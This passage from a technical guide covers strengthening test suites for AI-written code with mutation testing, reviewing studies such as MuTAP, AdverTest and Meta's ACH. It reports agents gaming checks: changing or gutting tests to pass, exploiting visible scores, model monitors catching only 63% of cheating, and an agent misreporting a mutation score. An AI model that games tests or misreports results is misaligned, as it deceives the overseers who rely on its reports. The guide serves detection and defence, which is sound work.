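None of the studies in this section compared protected tests with unprotected ones, so the case for protecting tests rests on reasoning. Protection reliably prevents an agent from passing by changing the tests, but the gaps in SpecBench came mainly from code fitted to the visible tests and from incomplete programs.

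Agents sometimes have good reasons to change a test, for example when the requirement has changed. Running the old tests on the new code gives the reviewer a list of tests to check. If a test fails in its old form and passes in the agent's version, the agent has changed what the test accepts, and the reviewer should compare the new version with the requirement. Deleted and skipped tests belong on the list too, even if the old versions still pass. The list should rarely be long, because in the Java study by Milanese and colleagues, agents removed all the assertions from fewer than 1% of the test methods they modified.

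The evidence for leaving this review to a model is weaker. Zhao and colleagues cite a collection of 517 recorded agent runs in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the cheating. In an earlier study, they had agents check their own work for signs of exploiting the visible score. In the best setting, this reduced exploitation on the graphics tasks from 78.5% of attempts to 59.1%, but increased it on the other tasks from 44.1% to 64.8%.

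## Strengthening weak checks and deciding when a pass counts

Once a team has a list of surviving mutants or missed seeded faults, it can use the list to improve the check.

### The repair loop

1. List the faults that the check missed.
2. Have a person or a model write tests for them.
3. Keep a new test only if it passes on the correct code and fails on at least one of the listed faults.
4. Measure again, and stop when new rounds no longer catch anything more.

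Take Suite B, which compares exact values but misses three of the six mutants of `price`. (In this section, the correct discount is 10 off, not 10%.) One of the three has `> 100` instead of `>= 100`, and a model might suggest these tests for it:

```
assert price(100, True) == 90      # keep
assert price(100, True) == 95      # discard: fails on the correct code
assert price(200, True) == 190     # discard: passes on the mutant
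```

The first test also kills the mutant with 101, so it is useful to run each new test on every survivor. Adding `price(150, False) == 150` kills the last survivor and produces Suite C.

The loop stops there because no mutants are left. Suite C still needs `price(99, True) == 99` to catch code that gives every member a discount, but the filter would now reject that test because it kills no new mutants. Tests written from the requirement should therefore stay in the suite even if the filter rejects them.

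A new test should also pass on the correct code several times in a row, because a flaky test can kill a mutant by chance. A test that fails at random a third of the time has a 44% chance of passing two runs in a row, but only a 13% chance of passing five.

The loop works for other checks too. For a linter, the repair is a new rule, and for an AI reviewer it may be a new question in the prompt. Either change is worth keeping if the check then reports the fault it missed and does not flag the corrected code.

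The second measurement, taken after the suite is repaired, needs faults that weren't used to repair it. If a suite misses 12 of 30 past faults and somebody writes a test for each of the 12, it will catch all 30 but may still miss others. A team with 40 past faults could use 20 to repair the suite and the other 20 to measure the result, as long as nobody writing the tests has seen the second 20.

### MuTAP

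*Effective Test Generation Using Pre-trained Large Language Models and Mutation Testing* (Moradi Dakhel, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) presents MuTAP, an early version of this loop for Python. MuTAP prompts a model to write tests and finds the mutants that survive them. For each survivor in turn, it prompts the model again with the mutant, the existing tests and a statement that those tests can't detect the fault. Finally, it drops any test that doesn't raise the mutation score.

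Llama 2 Chat's first tests caught 1,512 of 1,710 faulty programs that students had written for five assignments. The loop raised this to 1,623, catching 111 of the 198 programs that the first tests had missed. Because all the programs come from five assignments, a few good tests may explain much of the gain.

MuTAP runs the function on each test's input and, if the result differs from the expected value, overwrites the expected value. This was harmless in the experiment because MuTAP generated its tests from correct solutions, but it is unsafe for new code, which may be faulty. Suppose `price` has the `>` fault and the model suggests `price(100, True) == 90`. MuTAP would change the 90 to 100, so the only test that detected the fault would now pass on the faulty code and fail once the fault was fixed. A safer loop would set such tests aside for review by someone who knows the requirement.

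### AdverTest

MuTAP's mutants come from fixed rules and stay the same throughout. *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model that writes new ones. After each round of tests, this model adds mutants on lines that no test has run and on lines where earlier mutants survived. The first model then writes tests for the new mutants that survive, and the process always ends with this step.

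This tool, AdverTest, detected 66.6% of 200 real Java faults from Defects4J when it used DeepSeek-V3.2. With the same model, HITS, the best earlier tool that uses a language model, detected 61.4%. With the weaker model GPT-OSS-120B, AdverTest detected 57.1% and HITS detected 33.9%. The paper reports that AdverTest's advantage is statistically significant, but the significance test pools results from both models, so it is weaker evidence for the 5-point difference with DeepSeek.

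A smaller experiment with 50 of the faults and GPT-OSS-120B shows which kind of feedback helps.

| What the test-writing model learned after each round | Faults detected | Line coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one round only) | 13 of 50 | 69% |
| Which lines had not run | 17 | 80% |
| That some mutants had survived, but not which | 20 | 78% |
| Which of the Java tool Major's mutants had survived | 23 | 86% |
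| Which of the second model's mutants had survived | 27 | 88% |

Naming the surviving mutants helped more than naming the lines that had not run. The last two rows differ by only four faults, which could be chance, so a team that already has an ordinary mutation tool can start with it.

All the tools in this comparison generated tests from the fixed version of the code, so the results apply to regression tests, not to tests of code an agent has just written.

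### Tests for the faults a company fears most

Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a version of the loop for one kind of fault at a time. The system is called ACH, and its first use was for privacy. It works in these steps:

1. A model reads a description of a past privacy fault, a class from the codebase and the existing tests, and writes a version of the class with similar faults.
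2. ACH keeps the faulty version only if it builds and passes the existing tests.
3. The model judges whether the faulty version really behaves differently from the original.
4. The model writes tests that should pass on the original and fail on the faulty version.
5. ACH runs the tests and keeps those that pass reliably on the original and catch the fault.
6. An engineer reviews each test like any other change.

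Between October and December 2024, Meta ran ACH on 10,795 classes from apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram. ACH generated 9,095 faulty versions that built and passed the existing tests. A language model classified 4,660 of them as behaving differently from the original code, and ACH produced 571 tests. Of these, 277 added no line coverage, so a tool that keeps only tests that increase coverage would have discarded nearly half.

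Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed. The rate was 90% at Messenger and 56% at WhatsApp, a difference that Foster and colleagues think may reflect team culture. Only 36% of the tests seemed relevant to privacy. Engineers often accepted the others because they covered new code or an awkward special case. Acceptance therefore shows that engineers found the tests useful, but it doesn't show that the tests will catch privacy faults.

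The judge in step 3 recognised only 47% of the equivalent mutants. In 93 of 381 sampled cases, the model had added only a comment announcing a bug, which could mislead the judge, and had changed no code. Removing the comments and discarding identical code before the judge ran raised the recognition rate to 96%. Engineers never saw these harmless versions, because no test can pass on the original and fail on an identical copy.

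### Tests for a pending change

ACH's tests pass on the current code and guard against later changes. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls these *hardening* tests and distinguishes them from *catching* tests, which are meant to find a new fault in a change before it merges. A catching test for an existing behaviour passes before the change and fails after it.

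Such a failure doesn't always mean a fault. If a change deliberately replaces the discount of 10 with one of 10%, a test that expects 140 for a purchase of 150 should fail. Hardening tests use the current code as the standard for correct behavior, whereas these catching tests use the previous version. They therefore suit an agent that edits existing code, but they can't check an entirely new function.

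*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of generating catching tests. The simpler one treats the change itself as a mutant and prompts a model for a test that tells it apart from the old code. The other prompts a model to identify what the change is meant to do and how it could go wrong, turns those risks into mutants of the old code, and generates tests that kill them. The simpler method found a difference in behaviour for 4.0% of the changes it tested, and the other for 7.9%.

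People and automated judges then screened the failures, and the team asked engineers about 41 of them. Eight were real faults, and four of those would have caused serious failures in production. The precision of the reports, meaning the share that were real faults, was therefore 19.5%, though with 41 cases the true share could be from about 10% to 34%. The study gives no detection rate because nobody knows how many faults the tests missed.

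Engineers spent little time on each false alarm, so they could handle four for every real fault, a rate that would make many checks unbearable. Instead of debugging a test, they answered a short question about whether a change in behaviour was intended, which took a few minutes at most. For `price`, the question could be "A member who spends 150 used to pay 140 and now pays 135. Is that expected?"

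### How much further rounds add

Comparing a repaired test suite with a separately generated one can mislead, because a model's first attempts vary so much. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write five suites for one module from the same prompt, and they killed between 29 and 45 of the same 69 mutants. A repaired suite could therefore beat an unrepaired one just because its first version happened to be better.

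Otterson avoided this by saving each first suite and starting the further rounds from that copy. The experiment used four Python modules with five first suites each. In every round, the model received the surviving mutants and wrote tests for them, and a new test had to pass twice on the correct code. There were at most four rounds, and they ended early if two in a row killed no mutants. Otterson published the plan before running the experiment, so the results could not influence the choice of analysis.

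On average, the further rounds killed 78% of the mutants that the first suite had missed, with a 95% interval of 59% to 94%. The average was 99% for one module and 50% for another, where the model killed five of the ten missed mutants every time.

This is good evidence that a model can write tests for faults it has been shown, but not that the new tests detect 78% of other faults, because the mutants used to score the suite were the same ones the model had seen. Four modules are also too few for a reliable interval, and two of them were Otterson's own projects. The paper has a single author and discloses that an AI assistant drafted the text. Otterson has published the plan, records and analysis code, so others can check the calculations.

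### A false result with a tiny p-value

An earlier experiment in the same paper tested whether a model from another company would be better at finding what Claude had missed. In the first analysis, GPT-5.6 Terra killed every mutant that Claude killed, plus 217 more. The p-value was 9.5 × 10<sup>−66</sup>, the chance of 217 fair coins all landing the same way up.

The difference was an artifact of a length limit. The program that ran the experiment cut off Claude's replies at 16,000 tokens. An incomplete test file is useless, so the program rejected it, recorded a reason that seemed unrelated to length, and credited Claude with no kills. GPT-5.6 Terra's replies were much shorter, so the limit didn't affect them.

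When Otterson raised the limit and repeated the affected runs, the number of mutants that separated the models in one module fell from 32 to zero. The other 185 came from a module where the repeat run kept failing for another reason, so Otterson dropped that module from the comparison. In the corrected results, only five mutants separated the models, all in one module, and the p-value was 0.0625.

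A p-value estimates how easily chance could produce a difference, but it doesn't show whether the difference comes from a better model or from a fault in the program that runs both models. No automated safeguard caught the problem either, because nothing had crashed. It was found in a final review of the finished analysis, which examined why those particular rounds had failed.

The program now compares the length of each reply with the limit and records whether the reply was cut off. Three more replies were cut off in the second experiment, even with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Claude still got no credit for those rounds, but the records showed that a cut-off reply was the reason.

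### Checking the validation

Validation is itself a check and can also fail silently. Otterson also found a crash that would have made every mutant seem to survive, and a setting that kept new tests from running. Either would have made a good suite look useless. The opposite error is more dangerous. If a missing library makes every test fail, every mutant counts as killed and the suite scores 100%.

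Two extra versions of the code help expose both errors: one that raises an exception on its first line, which must fail the tests, and an unchanged copy, which must pass them. Otterson used a version like the first to confirm that the test runner was picking up newly written tests.

Neither version would have exposed the cut-off replies, because those tests never reached the runner. To expose them, the report has to show how many tests the model wrote, how many the filter rejected and why. If the filter rejects far more tests from one model than from another, someone should read a few of the rejected replies before comparing the models' scores.

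An agent can also misreport a mutation score. Claude told a developer at the consultancy Test Double that the final score was 96.30%, but the developer's own run gave 94.44%.

### A record for each check

A team can rely on these measurements later only if someone records them. The table is an example with invented figures. The ranges are 95% intervals, and the false alarms come from running each check on clean changes.

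| Check | Fault class | Detected | False alarms | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Wrong prices, from past fixes | 18 of 30 (42% to 75%) | 1 of 50 (0.4% to 10%) | 2 October 2026 |
| Semgrep | SQL injection, planted | 24 of 25 (80% to 99%) | 3 of 40 (3% to 20%) | 2 October 2026 |
| AI reviewer | Double payments, seeded | 14 of 20 (48% to 85%) | 12 of 40 (18% to 45%) | 5 October 2026 |
| None | One customer reading another's orders | Not measured | Not measured | |

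The last row is easy to forget but may be the most useful, because it shows that passing every check in the pipeline provides no evidence about that fault. The record should also include the versions of the model, prompt, tools and settings, and where the team keeps the test faults. Coding agents should not have access to that location.

### Setting the bar

Whether a pass is enough depends on what a missed fault would cost. Suppose a person can review the change for a cost *R* and would find a share *r* of the remaining faults, and each missed fault costs *C*. If *q* is the share of passing changes that are faulty, the review saves *q* × *r* × *C* on average. It is worth less than it costs if

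$$q < \frac{R}{r \times C}$$

If a review costs $50 and finds half of the faults, and a wrong price that reaches customers costs $2,000, the limit for *q* is 5%. If 10% of pricing changes are faulty before the tests run, a suite that detects 60% of them leaves 4.3% of the passing changes faulty. That is below the limit, so a pass is enough in this example.

But the 60% comes from only 30 faults. If the true rate is 42%, the bottom of the interval, 6.1% of the passing changes are faulty and the review is worth doing. It is safer to use the bottom of the interval until a larger sample of faults narrows it. The 10% is also uncertain, so it helps to repeat the calculation with other values. At 15%, even a suite that detects 60% of faults would miss too many.

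For a fault that costs $20,000, the limit falls to 0.5%, and the tests would have to detect more than 95% of the faults. Under the sample-size rule for seeded faults, showing this would take about 67 faults with no misses. Few projects have that many past payment faults, so changes to payment code will usually need a human review even when the checks pass. So will changes that could cause harm money can't repair, such as leaking medical records.

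### Combining two checks

Suppose one check detects 60% of faults and another detects 50%. Out of 100 faults, the first misses 40. If the checks are independent, the second catches half of those, and 20 get past both:

$$(1 - 0.6) \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.2$$

If the second check catches only faults that the first also catches, the 40 that the first misses all get through. In the best case, the second catches all 40. A team can't tell which case it has from the two detection rates alone.

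Some overlap is likely even if the checks have nothing in common, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose half of the faults are easy, and the checks detect 90% and 80% of those. The other half are hard, and the checks detect 30% and 20% of those. The averages are still 60% and 50%, but now 29% of the faults get past both checks instead of 20%.

Checks that use the same model may overlap further, because a gap in the model's knowledge affects all of them. Direct evidence for this is limited. In Otterson's second experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra's kill rate on the mutants left by Claude's first suites was 18 percentage points higher than Claude's. In the module where Claude always killed only five of the ten survivors, GPT-5.6 Terra killed all ten in four runs out of five. This is consistent with a shared blind spot, but GPT-5.6 Terra may just be better at that kind of test. One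 run with a cut-off reply also accounted for more than half of the total difference in kills, and excluding it reduces the gap from 18 points to 13.

Becker and colleagues had three automated judges, two using language models and one using fixed rules, decide which test failures were false alarms. The two language-model judges agreed with each other slightly more than expected by chance, and the rule-based judge agreed with neither. Low agreement could mean that the judges notice different things, which would favor combining them, or that some of them are guessing. All but one of the significant differences between accepted and rejected changes came from the simpler test method, so the case for combining the judges is still tentative.

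Using a different company's model doesn't guarantee independence either. Otterson cites a 2025 paper, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which argues that models increasingly make the same errors. An AI reviewer, a scanner and a test suite based on the requirement are more likely to have different weaknesses than three AI reviewers.

The reliable way to measure the combined miss rate of two checks is to run both on the same faults and count the ones that neither reports. If both miss the same 12 of 40 faults, the combined miss rate is about 30%, regardless of what one would estimate from their separate rates.

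### False alarms and ignored warnings

False alarms also accumulate across checks. If two independent checks wrongly reject 10% and 20% of sound changes, together they reject 28%. An extra check can therefore do more harm than good if it catches few new faults.

Because most changes are sound, even a modest false-alarm rate can produce more false warnings than real ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty. A check with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% flags 12 faulty changes and 98 sound ones. A developer who has investigated about eight false warnings for every real one has good reason to expect the next to be false, and may start dismissing warnings unread. If developers dismiss half the warnings unread, the detection rate in practice falls from 60% to about 30%.

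How many false alarms people will tolerate depends on how long each one takes to check. Becker and colleagues point out that an engineer can quickly tell whether a value should have changed from true to false, but needs far longer to judge a change in the order of items in a large data structure. They would therefore accept ten times as many false alarms about true-to-false changes as about reordered items.

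A team can measure whether a check keeps faults out of merged code by seeding a fault and following the warning through to the merge decision. If the check reports the fault but somebody still merges the change, the fault counts as missed. The team should remove warnings that people usually dismiss, or make them optional, so that the warnings that block a merge deserve attention.

### When to measure again

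A detection rate is measured for one version of a check on one kind of code, and the rate can become out of date if either changes.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model that writes the code | Detection rates for the important fault classes, including faults from the new model's code |
| The AI reviewer's model or prompt | All seeded faults and clean changes |
| The test framework or runner | A deliberate failure, the number of tests that run, and the mutation score |
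| Scanner rules or settings | A planted violation and a safe version for each important rule |
| The pipeline's settings | An attempt to merge a failing change |

Retesting a check on the old faults shows whether it has become worse. Each retest should also include some new faults, because people may have adjusted the check to the old set. The quickest tests, such as planting a violation that must produce a warning, can run every night.

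A fault that reaches production is the most informative result. The team should find out which check ought to have caught it, correct that check's record, and add the fault to the set. If no check covers that kind of fault, the team should add a new row to the record.
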